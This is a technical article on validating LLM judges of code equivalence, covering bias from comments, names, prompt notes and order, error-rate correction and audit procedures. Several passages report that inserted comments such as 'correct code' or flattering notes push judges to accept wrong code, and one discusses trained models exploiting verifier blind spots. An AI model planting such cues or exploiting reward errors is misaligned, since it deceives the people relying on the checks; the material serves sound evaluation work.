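After harmless edits, GPT-4-turbo rejected 21% of the Java functions and 36% of the Python functions that it had previously accepted. GPT-3.5-turbo rejected 46% and 54%. Both models rejected at least 88% of the versions with bugs, and GPT-4-turbo rejected 97% of those in Python. GPT-4-turbo therefore responded to behaviour, but also to edits that should not matter. Some of the reversals may be ordinary variation between runs, because the experiment included only functions that the judges had already accepted and did not resubmit them unchanged.

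### Comments, names and unused code

Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, measured six such influences separately. For each of five programming languages, they took 200 beginners' contest problems, each with one correct and one wrong solution written by people. They removed all comments from the solutions, then added a comment, renamed the variables or inserted a function that nothing calls. The judges saw the problem and one solution, and reasoned before answering. The table gives the share of correct and wrong Python solutions that three of the judges accepted.

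| Change to the code | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85% / 37% | 64% / 19% | 49% / 17% |
| Comment: "correct code" | 92% / 49% | 83% / 35% | 83% / 42% |
| Comment: an expert wrote this | 85% / 39% | 63% / 19% | 46% / 17% |
| Comment: a beginner wrote this | 80% / 29% | 53% / 13% | 50% / 15% |
| Comments that misdescribe the task | 61% / 18% | 49% / 15% | 25% / 7% |
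| Variable names of 24 random letters | 87% / 45% | 73% / 31% | 50% / 18% |
| One unused function | 78% / 33% | 61% / 20% | 44% / 17% |

The words "correct code" made all three judges accept more solutions of both kinds, and misleading comments made them accept fewer. Claims about the author mattered less. Across all the languages and the six general-purpose judges, misleading comments changed accuracy by 15 points on average, while saying that a beginner wrote the code changed it by about 6.

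The two figures in a cell usually move together, so these changes mostly affect how readily a judge accepts code, not how well it tells correct code from incorrect code. Overall accuracy can therefore rise while precision falls. With the comment "correct code", Llama's average accuracy rose from 66% to 71% because it had been rejecting too much code. In a pool where half the solutions are correct, its precision would have fallen from 75% to 67%.

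Small amounts of unused code had no consistent effect, but larger amounts raised acceptance. When Moon and colleagues inserted eight unused functions, Gemini 2.0 Flash accepted 53% of the wrong Python solutions, up from 37%. RepoST's scripts also contain a lot of code besides the function being judged, but nobody has tested whether their helpers and mocks have the same effect.

The researchers also told Gemini to write test cases before judging, but not to run them. This made it somewhat less sensitive to the changes, but its accuracy on unchanged code fell from 72% to 67%. The comment "correct code" still raised its acceptance of wrong solutions from 30% to 37%.

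Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension*, replaced the names in a function with placeholders such as `var0`, or with names from an unrelated function. The models, which included GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-Coder-V2, generally did worse at tasks such as matching code to a description. When the names came from an unrelated function, the models often described what that function did. The effect was smaller when the nearby code was enough to determine the answer. So names probably influence a judge of rewritten code most when they belong to a helper whose body the prompt leaves out.

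### Notes about the code, and which program comes first

The prompt can also sway the judge. Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (*Bias in the Loop*, 2026) tested this on pairs of programs from CodeJudgeBench, where the judge has to pick the correct one and their order is already known to affect the choice. They left the code unchanged and added a note about each program, such as that the first was a refined revision and the second an unrefined draft. The next table shows how often Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, a small open model, picked the correct program.

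| Description of the first program | Correct program first | Correct program second |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 44% |
| A refined revision | 87% | 17% |
| Confident in tone | 93% | 8% |
| Long and detailed | 30% | 72% |

The average of the two orders stays between 50% and 53% in every row, so this judge did little better than guessing, and the notes mainly determined which position it favoured. If Zhao and colleagues had always put the correct program first, calling it confident would have seemed to raise accuracy from 61% to 93%.

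They ran a larger GPT model only with the correct test listed first. It picked that test 77% of the time without a note, 84% when the note called the test confident in tone, and 63% when the note credited it to the well-known model AlphaCode2. The notes changed the model's verdicts, but because the correct test always came first, the increase in accuracy may just mean that the model favoured the first position more. The fall with AlphaCode2 shows that a flattering note can also make the model less likely to pick the code it describes.

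Repeatability can be just as misleading. On the program pairs, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B gave the same verdict twice 59% of the time without a note. This rose to 86% when a note described the first program as confident, because the model was following the note.

The judge's prompt should therefore leave out who wrote a rewrite, whether it is a second attempt, and whether another model has approved it. RepoST's prompt to GPT-4o does include the fact that someone revised the function so that it can run in isolation. The judge needs some of this context for the task, but the sentence's effect on its verdicts is unknown.

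### Asking for an explanation or a fix

*Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* tests how asking a judge to explain its verdict affects its errors. It compares three prompts on more than 700 Python problems, each with a correct and a buggy solution. One prompt requires only a yes or no, another also requires an explanation, and the longest requires an explanation and a corrected program if the answer is no. The table shows false rejections, then false acceptances, on HumanEval.

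| Judge | Verdict only | With explanation | With explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26% / 2% | 59% / 0% | 73% / 0% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 26% / 2% | 34% / 1% | 36% / 1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 26% / 9% | 23% / 7% | 34% / 5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57% / 17% | 87% / 7% | 84% / 6% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 36% / 7% | 31% / 15% | 49% / 5% |

Asking for an explanation alone had mixed effects, but the longest prompt raised false rejections for every model on all three of the study's benchmarks. On MBPP, GPT-4o's false rejections rose from 36% to 88%. The problems and solutions were the same for every prompt, so the increase can't be explained by ambiguous problems, although some of the rejections may be reasonable because short problem descriptions can allow more than one behaviour.

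Both longer prompts ask for the verdict before the explanation, so in a model that simply writes its answer in order, the explanation can't have caused the extra rejections. The request itself seems to have made the judges stricter, perhaps because instructions for repairing the code suggest that something is wrong with it.

In 48% of 4,190 false rejections with an explanation, the judge claimed there was a logic error, often without a checkable example. In 14% it added a requirement that was not in the description, in 13% it reported a nonexistent boundary error, and in 12% it misread the description. GPT-4o sometimes rejected code while giving reasons why the code was correct.

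*Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* also proposes using the judge's own fix to check a rejection. When a judge rejects a program, a script runs both the program and the judge's corrected version. If both pass the tests and behave the same, or if only the submitted program passes, the script changes the verdict to correct. This cut the average false rejection rate on HumanEval from 55% to 16%, while GPT-4o's false acceptance rate rose from 0% to 2%. But the script relies partly on the benchmark's own tests, which are nearly enough to decide which programs are correct, so a pipeline with tests that good would hardly need the judge.

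When the original function won't run, a script could still run the rewritten function and the judge's corrected version on the same inputs. If their outputs never differ, the verdict would go back to undecided, as it does when a proposed witness test shows no difference. This check would need its own validation.

### What changes with two functions

Crupi and colleagues found that ambiguous descriptions and unknown project context cause some false acceptances. Both matter less when the judge has the original function, which shows what the code should do. The judge can still misread a statement or invent a fault.

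The most direct evidence comes from *LLMs are Brittle to Simple Code Transformations*, which also compares contest programs with edited copies of themselves. Starting from pairs of identical programs, the researchers made 200 pairs with up to five harmless edits and 200 with at least one harmful edit. They checked the effect of the edits by running the contest's tests.

| Judge | Harmless edits, pair rejected | Harmful edits, pair accepted |
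|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3% | 19% |
| GPT-4o, reasoning first | 1% | 34.5% |
| GPT-5-nano | 1.5% | 9.5% |
| GPT-5.1 | 9.5% | 7% |

Before the edits, all three models had accepted every pair in the harmless group. Afterwards they rejected 1.5% to 9.5% of them, much lower than GPT-4-turbo's 21% and 36% when it judged functions against a description, even though these programs could have several edits. The models and programs differ, so having the original to compare with may explain only part of the improvement. Gheyi and colleagues also found that adding a comment or an unused variable to one of two Java programs hardly changed the verdicts.

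Asking GPT-4o to reason before answering made it accept more pairs of both kinds, including many more of the harmful edits. On the task with a description, by contrast, asking for explanations and fixes had made the judge reject more. The prompts differ, since one asks for reasoning before the verdict and the other for a justification afterwards, but a prompt that makes a judge stricter on one task may not make it stricter on the other.

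None of these comparisons tests a false comment or a claim about the author. Moon and colleagues say it is an open question whether a reference program would weaken or strengthen the effects they found. A judge can check a comment against the original, which should help. But in a bulk pipeline, the model that made a mistake may also write the comment saying nothing has changed.

### Count the reversals

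A builder can measure these influences without labels, because a harmless change to the input doesn't affect the correct verdict. Each check below takes one extra call per pair.

1. Repeat the call with nothing changed. This gives the amount of ordinary variation, which was substantial for GPT-o4-mini in the contest study by Sun and colleagues.
2. Remove the comments and documentation strings from both functions.
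3. Rename the local variables, giving a name that occurs in both functions the same replacement in each. Leave parameters and global names alone, since other code may use them.
4. Show the two functions in the other order, with each keeping its label as original or rewritten.

For Python, this function does the second check. Parsing the code drops the comments, and the loop removes the documentation strings.

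```python
import ast

def strip_comments(code):
    tree = ast.parse(code)
    kinds = (ast.Module, ast.ClassDef,
             ast.FunctionDef, ast.AsyncFunctionDef)
    for node in ast.walk(tree):
        if isinstance(node, kinds) and ast.get_docstring(node) is not None:
            node.body = node.body[1:] or [ast.Pass()]
    return ast.unparse(tree)
```

It also standardises the layout, so to isolate the effect of comments, the builder should compare its output with a version that has the same layout but keeps the comments. If a comment states which inputs are valid, the builder should add that information to the prompt before removing the comment.

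Suppose a judge sees 200 pairs in both orders and gives these verdicts.

| | Rewritten first: equivalent | Rewritten first: different |
|---|---|---|
| **Original first: equivalent** | 120 | 14 |
| **Original first: different** | 10 | 56 |

The verdict reverses on 14 + 10 = 24 pairs, or 12%. One of the two verdicts on each of these pairs must be wrong, so at least 24 of the 400 verdicts are wrong. The judge's average error rate over the two orders is therefore at least 6%. If the verdict reverses on a share *r* of pairs, the average error rate is at least *r*/2.

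When each pair has more than two versions, the number of verdicts on the smaller side of a split is the minimum number of errors. Four verdicts that split three to one contain at least one error, and an even split contains exactly two. A change to "cannot tell" doesn't count toward this minimum, because neither answer has to be wrong.

The true error rate can be much higher than this minimum, because the judge may also be wrong both times on some of the 176 pairs where its verdict stayed the same. For example, a judge that accepts everything never reverses its verdict, even when the code is wrong. In the study by Crupi and colleagues, GPT-4-turbo reversed its verdict on 21% of the Java functions after harmless edits, which gives a minimum error rate of 10.5% averaged over the original and edited versions. The tests had labelled all of these functions correct, so every error was on the edited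 version, where the error rate was 21%.

The minimum error rate is also an estimate from a sample. With 24 reversals in 200 pairs, the 95% interval for the reversal rate is about 8% to 17%, so the data support a minimum of only about 4% for the whole pool.

The direction of the reversals helps to identify the cause. A split of 14 to 10 between the two directions could easily be ordinary variation. If removing the comments turned 22 acceptances into rejections and only 2 rejections into acceptances, the comments had probably been making the judge more likely to accept.

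A more direct check uses pairs that a witness test has already proved different. The builder adds a false comment to the rewritten function, like the one in `top_b` above, and asks the judge again. Since the functions differ, any acceptance is false. The builder also repeats the calls without the comment, and the increase in acceptances when the comment is present is an estimate of how many it causes.

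## Deciding what a verdict may be used for

A judge that accepts 10% of faulty rewrites may be good enough to filter training data but not to approve changes to a payment system. The harm done by accepting a faulty rewrite, or by rejecting a correct one, depends on how the verdict is used.

| Use | False acceptance | False rejection |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering training data | adds a wrong example | loses an example, often a harder one |
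| Building an evaluation set | distorts every model's score | makes the set smaller |
| Approving a refactoring | lets a bug through | costs a reviewer's time |
| Reporting a success rate | raises the rate | lowers the rate |

### One judge, two pools

Suppose a judge accepts 83% of equivalent pairs and 10% of non-equivalent ones, close to GPT-o4-mini's average rates on contest code. It judges 1,000 pairs from each of two pools.

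| | 95% equivalent | 20% equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalent pairs accepted | 789 of 950 | 166 of 200 |
| Non-equivalent pairs accepted | 5 of 50 | 80 of 800 |
| Acceptances that are right | 99% | 67% |
| Rejections that are right | 22% | 95% |

In the first pool, nearly every acceptance is right, but most would have been right without a judge. The judge rejects 45 faulty rewrites and 161 good ones, so a rejection is only a reason to look at the pair. In the second pool, a rejection is strong evidence of a difference, but a third of the acceptances are wrong. Someone who knows the judge's two error rates still needs the base rate to tell which situation applies.

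### Training data can absorb some errors

Wrong examples harm a model trained on them. *Unseen-Codebases-Domain Data Synthesis and Training Based on Code Graphs* (2026) trained models on generated problems about particular codebases. Without the filter on problems and answers, the share of tasks solved at the first attempt fell by 7.0% and 16.1% on two codebases, and by about 2% on two others.

A strict filter can also do harm, because it tends to remove difficult code. In *Verification Limits Code LLM Training*, Gureja, Tommasone and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on solutions that had passed model-written tests. Requiring two passed tests instead of one raised the average score by 3 points, but requiring more than two lowered it again. The stricter filters had removed a disproportionate share of the hard problems. In a separate comparison, training on sets with more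 hard problems gave scores 6 points higher than training on sets with more easy ones, even though a solution had to pass only 60% of its tests to be included.

*OpenCodeReasoning* (2025) reports that a model trained on 151,251 incorrect solutions scored 52.3% on LiveCodeBench, while the same model trained on equally many correct solutions scored 47.0%. The incorrect solutions came from harder problems. Correctness still matters, because when Gureja and colleagues kept the problems the same, training on correct solutions beat training on incorrect ones by 3 points.

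An equivalence judge can reduce the share of hard code in the same way. Suppose a fifth of the good rewrites in a pool are hard and the rest are easy. If the judge accepted 54% of the hard ones and 83% of the easy ones, which are GPT-o4-mini's acceptance rates for the hardest and easiest contest problems, hard rewrites would make up only 14% of the good rewrites it accepted. A builder can detect this by comparing the length and difficulty of the code before and after filtering. *Seed-Coder* (2025) reduced a similar loss of challenging examples by having a model write solutions together with tests, run them in a sandbox and revise the failures.

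False acceptances are more dangerous in reinforcement learning, where a model makes many attempts at a task and learns from the reward each one gets. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this research, concludes that the harm depends less on how often the checker is wrong than on whether the model can find an error and keep exploiting it. Random errors mostly delay learning, but errors the model can exploit can stop learning or make it collapse.

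Weak tests cause exploitable errors. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) points out that a faulty test suite accepts the same wrong program every time, and cites an audit in which 25–28.5% of the tasks checked in two public benchmarks accepted at least one wrong solution. Many studies of noisy rewards instead flip results at random on each attempt. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) does this in its controlled experiments and states that they do not model persistent blind spots. RepoST's mock that always returns "explicit" is one such blind spot, so tests like that need checking before anyone uses them as a reward, even if a few of them would do little harm in an ordinary training set.

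### Why RepoST's evaluation set has a stricter rule

RepoST's stricter rule for its evaluation set, identical syntax trees instead of GPT-4o's verdict, makes sense for three reasons.

A training set needs many examples, while an evaluation set can be small. The trees matched for about four fifths of the functions, so the strict rule had little downside. Errors in a training set are also easier to notice, because other benchmarks show whether the trained model improved, whereas an evaluation set is itself the benchmark. In a set of 296 functions, each function whose tests reject every correct solution lowers the highest possible score by about a third of a percentage point, and the score alone doesn't show whether a failure came from the model or the function. GPT-4o also had the best score, 39.5%, of the 12 models that Xie and colleagues evaluated on the set. If it had also been used to select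 the functions, its errors could have affected which ones it was scored on.

A rewrite may need a different body because the original depends on a package that won't install. Xie and colleagues give the example of a rewrite that reads web pages with a different library from the original. The strict rule keeps such functions out of the evaluation set, so the scores may not apply to code with dependencies that are hard to install.

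The rule doesn't cover the tests, which GPT-4o still judged. If one in ten of the test sets it accepted is bad, as in the small human study, about 30 of the 296 functions have bad tests. A second study provides better evidence. Nine computer science students tried to write 27 of RepoST's functions and solved 22. Each success shows that the function's tests accept at least one independently written solution, which a judge's verdict cannot show. The study doesn't show whether the tests reject wrong solutions.

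### Approving a refactoring

When verdicts are used to approve code, the useful number is how many pairs a reviewer must read to find one fault. In the pool where 95% of pairs are equivalent, the reviewer must read about 160 accepted pairs but fewer than five rejected pairs. Reading the rejected pairs is therefore worthwhile in most projects. Reading the accepted pairs too is worthwhile only if missing a fault is worse than doing about 160 reviews, assuming the reviewer always spots the fault.

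The balance changes quickly with the base rate. If 20% of the rewrites are faulty, roughly the rate Dristi and Dwyer found for the best models in their fuzzing study, one accepted pair in 34 is faulty. Few teams would merge changes at that error rate without tests or a human review, but they can still use the verdicts to choose which changes a person reads first.

### Correcting a reported rate

Suppose a team wants to report what share of its rewrites are equivalent. In the first pool the judge accepts 79%, although the true share is 95%. The team can correct for this because accepted pairs come from two sources:

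accepted share = true rate × true-acceptance rate + (1 − true rate) × false-acceptance rate

Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (accepted share − false-acceptance rate) / (true-acceptance rate − false-acceptance rate)

Here that is (0.79 − 0.10) / (0.83 − 0.10), or about 95%. Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. It can also convert a target into a threshold for the judge's acceptance rate, as *Noisy but Valid* (2026) does for failure rates. To support a claim that at least 90% of the rewrites are equivalent, the judge would have to accept clearly more than about 76% of them (0.10 + 0.73 × 0.90).

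The judge's two rates are estimates, so their uncertainty carries over to the corrected rate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a confidence interval that accounts for this uncertainty. If the two rates come from 100 labelled pairs of each kind, the 95% interval for the corrected rate runs from 86% to 100%. An interval that treats the verdicts as correct runs from 77% to 82% and misses the true value.

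Simulation gives a similar interval. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses it for a judge that decided whether two review comments make the same point. The judge's error rates came from 164 labelled pairs, and the simulation drew new values for both rates in each of 10,000 repetitions before applying the correction. The function below does the same for rewritten code. It treats the pairs as independent, but pairs of functions from the same repository may not be.

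```python
import numpy as np

def corrected_interval(accepted, n, true_acc, n_eq, false_acc, n_diff):
    rng = np.random.default_rng(0)
    a = rng.binomial(n, accepted, 10_000) / n
    t = rng.binomial(n_eq, true_acc, 10_000) / n_eq
    f = rng.binomial(n_diff, false_acc, 10_000) / n_diff
    return np.percentile((a - f) / (t - f), [2.5, 97.5])
```

It is often better to ignore the judge and report the share of equivalent pairs in a random labelled sample. Lee and colleagues work out when the correction gives a better estimate than this sample. For the example judge and a very large pool, the correction is better only if between about 26% and 64% of the pairs are equivalent.

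A third method, prediction-powered inference, adjusts the estimate from the labelled sample by the difference between the judge's acceptance rates on that sample and on the whole pool. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) shows that this method gives narrower intervals than the correction formula when the labelled items are a random sample of the pool. The paper's variance formulas give these approximate margins of error for the example judge, with 200 random labels and a pool of 10,000 pairs. The last row is for the version that sets how much weight the judge gets.

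| Method | 95% equivalent | 50% equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Labels alone | ±3.0 points | ±6.9 points |
| Correction formula | ±7.1 points | ±6.6 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±2.8 points | ±4.8 points |

When nearly all the rewrites are good, 10,000 verdicts barely improve the estimate. The correction formula does have one advantage, which is that it still works if the labelled pairs come from a pool with a different base rate, as long as the judge's two error rates are the same in both pools.

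A judge's error rates often differ between the models it assesses. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared answers to biology questions from Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate, but the judge's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with one shared set of error rates put it 33 points behind, with a confidence interval that excluded zero, because the judge was much better at assessing Qwen's answers than Gemma's. A team that compares two code-rewriting models therefore needs labelled pairs from each.

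The correction also fails when the two acceptance rates are close, because it divides by the difference between them. Mistral-7B's two rates on contest code were two or three points apart, so a one-point change in the accepted share would move the corrected rate by 33 to 50 points. Having too few labels can also make the corrected rate unreliable. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), one of a judge's two rates for one dataset was estimated from three labels, and three of the four corrected rates for that dataset were negative.

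A judge that misses most faults can make a bad system look good. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge that caught about a fifth of the defect patterns in a commercial chat agent. With such a judge, a reported defect rate of 10% could mean a true rate anywhere from 29% to 56%, and a reported rate of zero would give no information about the true rate. These figures are illustrative, because the judge's false alarms were not measured.

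### Grouping programs to estimate uncertainty

Some uses combine many verdicts, so that a single error matters less. *Functional Entropy* uses equivalence verdicts to estimate how likely a model's code is to be correct, without running it. The method assumes that a model that is sure of the solution will write programs that behave alike. It has these steps:

1. The model answers a programming problem once, then ten more times with some randomness.
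2. A judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, sorts the 11 programs into groups. The first program starts a group. Each later one joins the first group whose representative the judge calls equivalent to it, or else starts a new group.
3. The entropy of the group sizes, which measures how spread out the programs are, gives a confidence score. The score is 1 if all 11 programs are in one group and 0 if every program is alone.

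If all 11 programs are equivalent but the judge wrongly puts one in a group by itself, the score falls from 1 to 0.87, which changes the estimate but does not reverse it.

The study covers 1,711 problems in Python, Java and SQL, with code written by five models. It measures success by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct program scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing gives 0.5. Methods based on equivalence verdicts had the best AUROC in 11 of the 15 combinations of model and benchmark. They scored 0.83–0.87 on Python, 0.62–0.70 on Java and 0.66–0.84 on SQL. Entropy scores that relied on a model trained to compare the meaning of sentences were mostly near 0.5, because that model put almost all the programs in one group.

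The judge made errors fairly often. Running the code showed that 93–97% of the judge's groups with more than one program contained only programs with matching results. The judge also separated 10–18% of the Python programs from others that gave the same outputs on the tests. For SQL the figure was at most 42–45%, because some of the separated queries may really have differed. These false rejections lower the confidence score, which is safer than raising it. Replacing the judge with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite changed AUROC by at most 0.02, and using GPT-4o-mini lowered it by up to 0.07.

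The Python and Java prompt includes an instruction to treat "minor variations in edge case handling" as equivalent. A judge following it could accept `top_b`, which is wrong only at `n = 0`. This leniency is harmless for a rough confidence score but would be a serious fault in a prompt for approving rewrites, so the results don't validate the judge for that purpose. A wrong program can also get full confidence if the model misreads the problem the same way 11 times. *Functional Entropy* recommends running the code where good tests and a working environment exist.

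### A procedure for bulk checks

A team can combine these points with the checks from earlier sections as follows.

1. **State the use and the limit.** Before judging anything, write down what will happen to accepted code and what share of it may be wrong.
2. **Run what can be run.** Accept pairs with identical syntax trees once the helpers also match. Reject rewrites that don't compile and pairs that give different results on a valid input.
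3. **Judge the rest.** Ask about one function at a time, and require a witness test for each rejection where the code can run.
4. **Send stated classes to people.** Choose the classes in advance, so that nobody decides case by case which verdicts to trust.
5. **Audit the accepted items.** Have people label a random sample of them from every batch. If the sample misses the limit, hold back the batch.

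A small programming error can ruin the third step. In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026), a script searched a judge's answers for "CORRECT", so it also matched "INCORRECT". It reported 190 correct answers and no incorrect ones, an impossible result for such a small model. A script that searched for "Equivalent" would likewise accept "Not Equivalent". A script should compare the whole answer with the allowed answers, and someone should check the count of each verdict before using any verdicts.

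The classes for the fourth step should include pairs on which the judge answered "cannot tell" and pairs whose verdict changed between runs or when the two programs swapped places. They should also include long functions and code with several threads, because judges did badly on both, and difficult code in general. Aly and colleagues found that the directly prompted model picked the correct one of two solutions 94% of the time on easy problems and 45% of the time on hard ones. They also warn that a judge with no basis for a decision still gives a confident verdict with reasons, so relying on "cannot tell" answers is not enough. A person should review any code in which a fault would have serious consequences, whatever the verdict.

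The audit measures the precision of acceptance in the actual pool, so it doesn't depend on error rates from another study. Finding no errors in 59 accepted items supports a precision of at least 95%, as calculated earlier. For training data, a smaller sample of rejected items is also worth reading to see what kind of code the filter removes.

### When to validate again

A validation applies to one judge model, one prompt and one source of code.

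| What changed | What to do |
|---|---|
| Judge model | run the new model on the stored labelled pairs |
| Prompt wording | do the same, with some pairs that nobody used to write the prompt |
| Definition of equivalence | label the affected pairs again, then rerun the judge |
| Code source or rewriting model | label new pairs from the new source |

A new version of a model can give very different verdicts. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026) had language models review scientific papers. The share of papers accepted fell by 52 percentage points between two versions of Claude Opus and by 53 between two versions of Gemini. Rerunning the same version changed the verdict on at most five papers.

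A newer version of a model can be a more lenient judge than the old one. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, compared old and new versions of three open models as judges of research proposals. The new Qwen model was more lenient. The new Mistral model gave 93% of the proposals the same score, although it wrote a different, specific explanation for each. On 48 code-review items, the same model could still tell good from bad, so a test on one kind of material would have given the wrong idea of how it judges the other.

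Zhang and Yang propose testing a new judge with about 200 calls on items of known quality before it replaces an old one. If the new judge no longer distinguishes good items from bad, the team shouldn't use it. If it ranks the items differently, the team has to judge everything again. If it is only stricter or more lenient throughout, adjusting the scores is enough. Less adjustment is possible with a yes-or-no judge, because new error rates can be used to correct a reported percentage but not to identify which of the old acceptances the new judge would reject. A dataset should therefore record which model and prompt produced each verdict.

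Prompt changes need the same care, because a revision that fixes known errors can break cases that the judge used to get right (*PromptOps*, 2026). An unchanged judge can also become less accurate when the code it receives changes, because error rates can differ greatly between sources. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, one judge was wrong on 2% of the items from one product catalogue and 22% of those from another. Validation on a similar task doesn't replace validation on the task itself. *Can LLMs Replace Human Evaluators?* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) compared judges' scores with human scores on code translation, generation and summarisation, and found that agreement depended heavily on the task.

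If the accepted share suddenly drops from 79% to 70%, the team can check whether the judge has changed by running it again on the stored labelled pairs. If it rejects more of them than before, it has changed, perhaps because the provider updated the model without notice. If its verdicts are the same, the new code is probably either worse or of a kind the judge handles badly, and the team needs new human labels to tell which.
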